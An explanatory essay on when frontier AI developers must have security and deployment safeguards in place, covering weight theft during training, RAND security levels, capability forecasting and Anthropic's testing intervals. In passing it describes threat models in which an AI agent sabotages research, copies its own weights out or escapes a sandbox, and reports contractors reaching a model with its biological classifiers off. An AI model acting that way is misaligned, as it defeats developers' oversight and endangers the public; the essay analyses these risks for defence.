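# When required AI safeguards must be in place: before training, internal use or public release

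## At which stages can a safeguard be required?

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use different safeguards at different stages of a model's development. They may secure its files during training, monitor its behavior once their own staff start using it, and filter dangerous requests once the public has access. A timing rule requires a given safeguard to be in place before a given stage begins or continues. Most timing rules come from the companies' own safety policies, though a few laws now refer to those policies.

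The policies deal with severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines these as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

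A developer has to protect its model's weights. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the weights are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it.

Timing rules rest on the principle that a safeguard must be in place before the first stage at which the harm it prevents can occur. Applying this principle requires knowing who or what can access the model at each stage, and whether the developer can undo a mistake made at that stage.

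### From the first training run to the download

As a precaution, developers can remove examples containing dangerous knowledge from the data before training begins. The first large training run, called pre-training, feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Few people can access the model during this period: the engineers who run the job, perhaps the staff of an outside company that rents out the chips, and any intruder who breaks into either company's systems.

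A mistake at this stage is nonetheless hard to undo. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that stopping public or internal use of a model ends the risk from that use, but stopping a training run leaves weights that someone could steal. The developer can delete its own copies, but not copies that have already been stolen. Under the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), if a model unexpectedly passed a danger level during training, staff would lock down the weights at once and senior executives would decide whether to destroy them.

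Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on chosen examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. They also train it to refuse harmful requests. A growing share of improvements in capability comes from this stage, so a model may become dangerous some time after the large pretraining run has ended.

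During reinforcement learning, the model may also be able to reach other systems, because it now often runs code and uses software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had regarded its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, along with internal use, as its highest-risk work, since both can combine an advanced model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Staff can pause such a run and discard the resulting weights, but this does not reverse a break-in if the model has already got into another organisation's computers.

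Testing has no fixed place in the sequence. Developers alternate it with post-training, and sometimes test a checkpoint partway through the large training run. Testers, who may include people from outside the company, often work with the model in its least guarded form. OpenAI, for example, tests a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, in order to find out what a determined attacker could extract. The developer can end a test at any time, but here too it cannot undo what the model did with its tools.

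When a developer starts using a model internally, access widens from a small group of specialists to the developer's staff at large and to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to METR, an employee might misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and an agent pursuing a goal that nobody intended might sabotage research or copy its own weights to machines outside the company. Switching the model off prevents further harm of either kind, but it does not by itself repair sabotaged code that staff have failed to notice. Outsiders are unlikely to notice the problem either, because the public knows especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

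A developer may next give a few outsiders access to the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave the example of vetted cancer researchers who need biological capabilities that the company would not offer to everyone. Choosing who gets access is a safeguard, and the developer can cut any of them off because it still holds the weights. Limiting access to a few people can also justify a lighter rule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a low-risk release to a handful of trusted testers without the full assessment of dangerous capabilities that the company normally conducts before a new model's first external release, provided an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

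Public release as an online service opens the model to anyone with an account, including people who will search patiently for weaknesses. Users can sometimes get harmful answers despite safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. The developer can fix the weakness, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back the answers users already have. It may also be unable to withdraw the capability completely, because other developers can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. This technique, called distillation, can spread advanced abilities even when the original weights stay private.

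Some developers also let anyone download the weights, which they cannot then recall. Users can run the model where nobody monitors it and remove its protections, including those trained into it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required expert attackers to test every form of access the company offered. Anthropic acknowledged in it that a dangerous model might be unable to pass this test if the company released the weights.

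Reversibility depends mostly on who holds the weights, so it does not simply decline as a model moves towards the public. Theft during training and download after release both put the weights permanently beyond the developer's control, but in the stages between, the developer can at least stop further use.

### Capability thresholds and the two families of safeguard

Most models are not dangerous enough to need the strongest protections at any stage. Policies therefore combine the stage with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind finds its thresholds by tracing the main paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities each path requires. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each field of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat,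 and Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

When a safeguard is required can depend on which capability threshold a model reaches. At the High threshold, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before deployment and suitable security during development. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not it intends to release the model.

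There are two kinds of safeguards. Security safeguards stop people from stealing, leaking or altering the weights. Deployment safeguards limit the harm a model can do in use, and include refusals, classifiers (automatic filters on requests and answers), access limits and monitoring. Anthropic distinguished between the risks of "merely possessing" a powerful model and the risks of using it. The first version of its policy required security safeguards for training or continuing to train a model, and deployment safeguards for letting anyone use it, inside or outside the company.

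The division makes sense because neither kind of safeguard can replace the other. Anthropic estimated that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its refusals by retraining it, for less than 1% of the original training cost. Its policy therefore judged a model by its underlying knowledge at any point in training, regardless of whether the finished version refused requests. Securing the weights, in turn, does not stop a paying customer from asking the model for help with a weapon.

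The fit is less neat for harm that the model causes by itself. A sandbox, an isolated environment where a model can run code without reaching other systems, resembles a security safeguard, but it contains the model instead of keeping intruders out. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model's escape among the risks of possessing it, although the escape would happen during internal use. OpenAI treats protection against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, as separate from both security and protection against malicious users. Under either classification, this protection has to be ready well before public release.

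### When each threat begins

Many industries test a product just before they sell it. Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check for choking hazards, and this works because the main danger is to the customer. METR argues that powerful AI is closer to dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment. METR considers tests before release probably necessary, but argues that they come too late to protect against theft, misuse by staff or a model that misbehaves in training.

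In January 2025 this was an argument about what could happen. By August 2026 OpenAI had cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as one reason for tightening controls on research and training. The table lists the earliest stage at which each threat can arise.

| Threat | Earliest stage | What makes it possible | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | First large training run | Saved checkpoints that an intruder or insider can copy | Security safeguards |
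| Sabotage or unauthorised action by the model | Post-training, or an earlier test with tools | The model can run code and reach other systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Misuse by staff | Testing; on a larger scale, internal use | Employees can put requests to the model, sometimes without its refusals | Access limits, logging and monitoring |
| Misuse by the public | Public release; on a small scale, access for a few outsiders | People outside the company can put requests to the model | Refusals, classifiers, account controls |

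These are the earliest possible dates, and they matter only if the model is capable enough by then. A checkpoint from the first week of training may be worthless to a thief. Theft can also make the date in the last row earlier, because outsiders with a stolen copy can misuse a model that its developer has never released. So even someone who worries only about misuse by the public has a reason to put security first.

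Not all companies apply the principle in full. For models whose main danger is misuse, the 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires deployment safeguards only for external release, although the company's own staff could in theory misuse such a model earlier.

### Where the rules came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. Anthropic promised to have security measures in place before training a model at the next danger level, and deployment measures in place before using or releasing one. In December, OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was within a set limit, and would continue developing one only if that risk was within a second, higher limit. Google DeepMind (2024)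 published the first *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Four days later, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), announced at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, of which nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

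The Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies are voluntary. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework". Companies can rewrite these policies when they choose, and Anthropic had issued nine versions of its own by July 2026. Some laws have begun to build on these voluntary measures. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they set and assess their thresholds, and follow it. In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit both the California law and the EU code, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its decisions.

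## Why does the risk of weight theft begin during training?

A model's weights exist as files on the developer's computers from the first days of training, often many months before anyone outside the company can use the model. Whether the files need strong protection this early depends mainly on who can access them and what an unfinished model is worth to a thief. Developers may also need to start on defences early, because good ones can take longer to build than the model.

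### Checkpoints and the people who can reach them

Some of the chips in a large training run fail, so the training program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Engineers can then restart from the latest good checkpoint instead of from the beginning. Developers also keep older checkpoints for comparison, or to return to if the run goes wrong. By the end there may be many copies of the model at different stages, and the later ones are working models.

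The copies then spread as some researchers load a checkpoint to measure its abilities and others fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) to try out an idea. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. The first three usually begin before release. The report also lists 38 methods of attack, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy, which can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system.

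Research systems also tend to be more open than products. Customers of an online service exchange text with the model, while the weights stay on the company's servers. A researcher may need to inspect the weights, change them or run new code beside them, and that code often includes outside software. RAND considers much of this openness avoidable, since most work does not require free access to the full weights. A developer can give staff a software interface that lets them use a model without being able to copy it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

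An outsider can also get in by using an employee's access. The break-in at LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Monitoring may catch such an intruder, but it can have gaps. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters.

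### What an unfinished model is worth

A thief who takes a checkpoint from pre-training has few or no refusals to remove. Such a base model is awkward to use because it continues text instead of following instructions, but basic fine-tuning corrects this. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company's testers to do at least this fine-tuning, so that their results would reflect what a realistic attacker could achieve.

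A thief who steals a later version can also get around its safeguards, by cheaply retraining the model not to refuse and running it without the filters that surround a product. For example, Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that Fable 5 has classifiers that block a broader range of requests than those on Mythos 5, which remains available only by invitation. Someone who stole the weights could run them without either set of classifiers.

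Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged, but might be able to infer this from the weights.

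A thief could even finish training a stolen checkpoint. If a run takes 100 days and the thief copies the checkpoint from day 90, the remaining training would need about a tenth of the total computing, which would cost about $8 million for a $78 million model. The thief would also need chips, suitable data and people who know how to run such a job. Most criminals couldn't meet these requirements, but a state or a rival company could.

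Anthropic left some safety margin in its tests in case someone stole a model in the following months and developed it past a capability threshold, using methods available to a moderately resourced group. A checkpoint can therefore need protection before the model is dangerous.

The value of a pre-training checkpoint depends on how the developer builds the finished model. If most of the model's ability comes from long reinforcement learning, someone who steals the base model misses most of that ability, and the later checkpoints are the valuable ones. Pre-training and reinforcement learning both still happen before release. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to create or improve a model.

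### Two illustrations of exposure

Both of the following examples use invented numbers to show the scale of the problem.

**Illustration 1.** If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the whole model is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits per second. A security team that needs an hour to respond to an alarm would have time to stop the slower copy but not the faster one.

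Developers can exploit this by limiting how fast data leaves the secure network. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days. The limit has to apply at the edge of the network because the training program must save full checkpoints quickly. RAND includes limits built into hardware among its stronger measures, but its experts argued heatedly about them. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

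A thief can shorten the copying time by compressing the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves every figure above, though it reduces the model's quality somewhat. The limit also does not stop someone who gets into the building and copies the files directly, because a terabyte fits on a memory card.

**Illustration 2.** Suppose a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold on day 60 of training, and the company releases it on day 210, after further training, testing and internal use. If the company raises its security only at release, the model has only the old security for 150 days, or about five months, after crossing the threshold. If the chance of theft is 1% each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months, the chance of at least one theft in those five months is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

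Nobody knows the monthly risk of theft, and the total risk depends heavily on it. At 0.1% a month the total is about 0.5%, and at 3% it is about 14%. The monthly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. Employees know about an unreleased model before outsiders, who may not know that it exists, let alone that it is dangerous, so outsiders' interest may rise sharply once the company announces it.

The calculation also leaves out anyone who broke in before day 60. According to RAND, most advanced and persistent attackers stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Such an intruder could wait for a better checkpoint. A company that strengthens its defences on the day a model crosses the threshold has to find any intruders already inside, as well as keep new ones out.

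Delaying a release for safety reasons can make the gap longer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. The delay kept a model with strong hacking abilities away from the public, but it could not protect the weights. If Anthropic had planned to raise its security only at release, each week of delay would have left the weights exposed for another week.

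### RAND's security levels and the time they take

The strength of the defences needed depends on who might attack. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It sorted attacks into five groups by the resources behind them, estimated which methods each group could use, and defined five security levels to match. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

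| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
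| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network for storage, eight independent layers |

Under the wording for SL5, which is more cautious than for the other levels, a developer could "plausibly" claim that such a system would stop most of these attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed strongly about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

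Companies do not publish their security levels. Lisa Thiergart estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

To move up to SL3, a developer has to find every copy of the weights, move them to a few controlled systems and rebuild the tools that researchers use every day. It also has to hire people. Anthropic expected that its ASL-3 security standard would require about 5–10% of all employees to do security or related work.

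SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up, because software protection alone is no longer enough at the most sensitive points. It also relies on confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. In mid-2024, this technique was not yet ready for regular use, and RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible". Reaching SL5 would take new research and probably help from national security agencies.

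RAND does not say how long each level takes to build, but it warns that some measures may take years. It advises companies that need to move up several levels quickly to start on the slowest measures immediately, alongside the easier ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend that work to protect research secrets at the highest levels include planning physical infrastructure, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if completion is years away.

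The main training run takes much less time than building the higher levels of security. A company that starts building them only when a test shows that a model is near a threshold may have to choose between pausing training and carrying on with inadequate protection. It may also be unable to rebuild a data centre while the run is using it. Work on the higher levels therefore has to begin well before training, when the company can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

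### Where known leaks and thefts occurred

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had been sharing LLaMA's weights with approved researchers when a copy appeared online.

The Mistral leak also happened after the developer had begun to share the model. When a model called Miqu appeared online, Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his explanation. The copy was quantised, or compressed by storing its numbers less precisely, and Mensch called it an old model, which Mistral had based on Meta's Llama 2. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes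 an unexpected powerhouse*, it still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one test, so even an outdated, compressed copy may be worth having.

Two cases from 2026 involved no confirmed theft of weights. In April, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could improve their security before a wider release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Fortune (2026).

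Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what appears to be the same episode. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors who labelled training data exploited a flaw to get a key that let them send requests to models. This access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. Because the model had stayed on Anthropic's servers, cutting off the contractors ended their access to it.

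In May 2026 hackers stole 450 repositories, or project folders, of Mistral's source code and training data, and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them. Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software kit and said its core systems were unaffected, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). This is the case closest to the training stage, since it involved the materials a company uses to build its models. Someone with a stolen checkpoint would also need code and data to finish training it.

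None of these four cases is a known theft of a checkpoint during a training run. They are better evidence of the risks from customers, contractors and suppliers than of the risks during training. But thefts are less likely than leaks to become public. Whoever leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted them online for everyone to see, whereas a spy would want to keep a theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The lack of a confirmed case among these four is therefore weak evidence that checkpoints are safe.

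### The case for lighter security

Strong security is expensive, and two leading developers have given reasons for not adopting the highest level. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. Previously, the only attackers it had excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and any "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against other employees. It does not say in the policy how many people can request access, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the exception covers.

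Anthropic based the change on how it expected harm to happen. Its threshold for biological and similar weapons concerned a model that could significantly help people who have basic technical training. The danger came from large numbers of these people using the model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. For its threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

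This reasoning has some force once a model is public, because anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, while stealing weights takes skill, access and a willingness to commit a serious crime. Before release, the public has no access to the model and so cannot jailbreak it, which leaves theft as one of the few ways an outsider could obtain an unguarded model. Anthropic could reply that this early risk is small compared with the risk after release. That depends on how well its other safeguards work, because the harder a model is to jailbreak, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft.

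Even if few people could steal a model, any one of them could spread it widely. One person at one of Mistral's customers made Miqu available to everyone on the internet. If an insider did the same with a dangerous model, many people would have an unguarded copy, which is the outcome that worried Anthropic. The company can fix a jailbreak, but it could not recall a leaked model. Insiders with the access, motive and recklessness to do this may be very rare, so the exclusion could still be a reasonable bet, though it depends on the character of a group whose size Anthropic has not published.

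Anthropic has since recommended much stronger safeguards for models that could replace a company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) advises the industry to ensure that even malicious insiders with maximal access, including the chief executive, could not use such a model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation alone.

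Google DeepMind weighs security against how much it slows innovation. A researcher who needs a colleague's approval for every experiment loses time each day, even if a theft never happens. For models that could greatly assist severe cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It accepts that powerful states might want such a model, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. For biological weapons it recommends the same level, partly because the groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

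The argument about biology assumes that the thief is also the user, but a thief could publish or sell the weights. The argument about cyberattacks seems weakest during training. Defenders can adapt to a released model because they know about it and can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic's early access for 40 companies was meant to give defenders a head start. If someone stole the model before that, attackers would have the head start.

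That head start would be temporary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, sixteen months after a theft, others could train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computing. Theft would then mainly bring forward a danger that was coming anyway. This is a reason for lighter security on models that many others will soon match, but a weak one for a model well ahead of the rest.

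Google DeepMind also argues that its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. As a rough illustration, suppose that four companies each have a model exposed for five months, with the 1% monthly risk used above. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 18%. If one company removed its own risk entirely, the chance would fall to about 14%, assuming thieves did not turn to the other three instead. One company's effort has a limited effect when its rivals have equally capable models. But if only one company has a dangerous model, the risk depends almost entirely on that company's security. A developer can be in that position during training without the public knowing.

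Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, even though this could slow innovation substantially. It expects that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to develop far more dangerous ones in a short time. If a company began work on SL4 only after tests confirmed that its model could automate this research, it could need years to reach that level.

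## Can a developer tell in time that a threshold is near?

Before training starts, a developer can only forecast what its model will be able to do. During training it can test checkpoints, but a thorough round of tests takes weeks, and the model keeps improving meanwhile. Developers therefore set a warning level somewhat below the real threshold and try to test often enough to catch a model that has passed the warning level before it reaches the threshold.

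### Forecasts before training

Developers can predict a future model's loss fairly well. Loss measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as training computation grows. A developer can train several small models, plot their losses and extend the curve to the large one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, this extrapolation fails for individual abilities because some appear abruptly. A company cannot tell from a forecast of loss whether its next model could help a novice troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure.

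Some researchers have tried to forecast particular abilities instead. The survey describes a 2024 method by Snell and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

How much warning this gives depends on how fast developers scale up. Scale is usually measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In October 2024 Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. It attributed a factor of 4.2 to more computation, 2.8 to better algorithms and 3 to better post-training, though the last figure was an informal guess. At that rate a fourfold increase takes less than five months, while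 the strongest security measures may take years to put in place.

Test scores, too, often follow simple curves when the training method stays fixed, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). But companies keep changing the method, and post-training can bring out abilities that the base model did not show, so models trained with similar amounts of computation end up with very different scores. The paper estimates the upper end of the scores that post-trained models achieve with a given amount of computation. That seems the right quantity for a safety forecast, because someone who stole a model might post-train it better than its developer did.

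A model may also have a dangerous ability that it rarely shows. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, a test of 100 tries has a 1% chance of catching it, while an attacker who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied how to predict success over very many attempts from a much smaller sample. They found statistical flaws in the standard methods, especially where data are scarce, and proposed a more reliable method. Their work helps a developer judge a model it already has, which is easier than judging its next one.

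Looking inside a partly trained model may give earlier warning than testing its behavior. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines a simple ability, copying a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. This ability depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. The researchers fixed their predictions before checking public checkpoints from two generations of the OLMo model family. In the first generation, the component had formed after 8 billion tokens of training, and the copying ability had appeared by 12 billion. In the second, the component was present at 1 billion tokens and the ability at the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which component to look for. The early sign of an ability as broad as planning a cyberattack is much less clear.

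None of this reliably predicts dangerous abilities before training, and Anthropic did not treat its own forecasts as reliable. Its 2023 policy required staff to forecast a model's abilities before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next danger level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and did not by themselves make any safeguard mandatory.

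METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies to adapt, relies more on forecasts. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer would use test results and scaling curves to write a safety case showing that the next round of training will not take the model past a threshold without the necessary safeguards in place. An outside organisation would have to approve the safety case. A developer that could not make the case could scale only as far as it could justify.

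### The arithmetic of Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic relied mainly on repeated tests. In 2023 it promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

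Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and a sixfold buffer sets the alarm at 100. Staff test the model each time its effective compute grows fourfold. In the worst case, it just passes a test at 99 units and doesn't set off the alarm until the next test, at 396. It can then grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 600. In general, the guaranteed margin is the buffer divided by the interval between tests, here 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

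Anthropic wanted this margin so that it could safely continue training during the tests. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a 1.5-fold increase takes about six weeks. Anthropic's 2024 version set a target of about a month for finishing the tests and deciding what to do, so the margin would have been enough, though not by much.

The result depends heavily on whether the buffer is sixfold. If the tests instead raise the alarm at a third of the dangerous level, or 200 units, a model can pass at 199 and reach 796 before the next test, well past the threshold of 600. Anthropic foresaw that higher danger levels might need tests at every doubling, which would give a margin of 3 with a sixfold buffer.

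Testers can also use up the margin by failing to draw out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic admitted in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) that it might have got slightly better results in some tests with standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged that its models were still far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. Close to a threshold, a neglected technique worth a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute would use up the whole margin.

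The capabilities of checkpoints from the middle of a training run are especially easy to underestimate, because the checkpoints have not been through post-training and their performance may not rise in proportion to computation. Anthropic promised to fine-tune such checkpoints before testing them, and considered giving them full post-training at higher danger levels, which would make the tests more accurate but slower.

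It is also hard to choose a test that is really easier than the threshold. Anthropic's staff called the alarm the "yellow line" and the threshold the "red line". For autonomous abilities, the red line in the 2023 policy was a 50% success rate on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's critical *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) pointed out that Anthropic had used five tasks of this kind as its yellow line. If they were a fair sample, a model exactly at the red line would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of them. Anthropic may have compensated by counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries, but an alarm made of threshold-level tasks has little built-in buffer.

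### Why the fixed buffer went

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. To set a warning point at a sixth of the dangerous level, a developer has to predict how test scores will change over the next sixfold increase in effective compute, which researchers find very hard to do. Anthropic instead promised informal estimates of how much its results would rise, through further training and better techniques, before the next round of tests.

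Anthropic also lengthened the time limit from three months to six. It had found that the shorter limit led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones and of improving their methods, and they had still finished one set of tests three days late. It kept the fourfold trigger but applied it only to gains in the pretrained model. For post-training gains it used calendar time, because it had no more precise way to measure them.

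By Anthropic's estimates of past growth, a fourfold gain in the pretrained model would take nearly seven months, so the six-month limit would usually come first. Total effective compute would grow by a factor of 5.9 in six months, almost the entire buffer that Anthropic was removing, compared with only 2.4 in three months. The longer interval left less room for error, though it may still have been worthwhile if it produced much better tests, because frequent tests are of little use if they miss the danger.

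Stein-Perlman thought six months between tests was acceptable for now. But he worried that once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, a test from several months earlier would be a poor guide to the model a company was about to release. Testing every final model would fix this, but he acknowledged that it would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests. He also noticed that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If it checked at five and a half months and again at seven and a half, the gap between tests could exceed six months.

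### What faster progress does to the interval

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much models now change between tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. METR estimates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks.

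From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.2-fold in six months (6 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.67 doublings) and about 1.8-fold in three. The three-month growth is roughly what the older trend produced in six months, so a company that wanted to keep the same margin would have to halve its interval.

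A limit set in effective compute adjusts automatically to faster progress, because the fourfold increase arrives sooner, but the time for testing still shrinks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If effective compute grew at twice the old pace of 35-fold a year (35², or about 1,200-fold a year), the 1.5-fold margin would last three weeks instead of six, which is too short for a month of testing.

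Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model.

### How far to trust time horizons

The time horizon is only a loose guide to dangerous abilities. It is measured on software tasks, so it gives little direct evidence of whether a model can help with laboratory work. Even for computing, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate tasks of that length to the model, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. An attacker who can retry may need far less reliability than that, while one with only one chance may need more.

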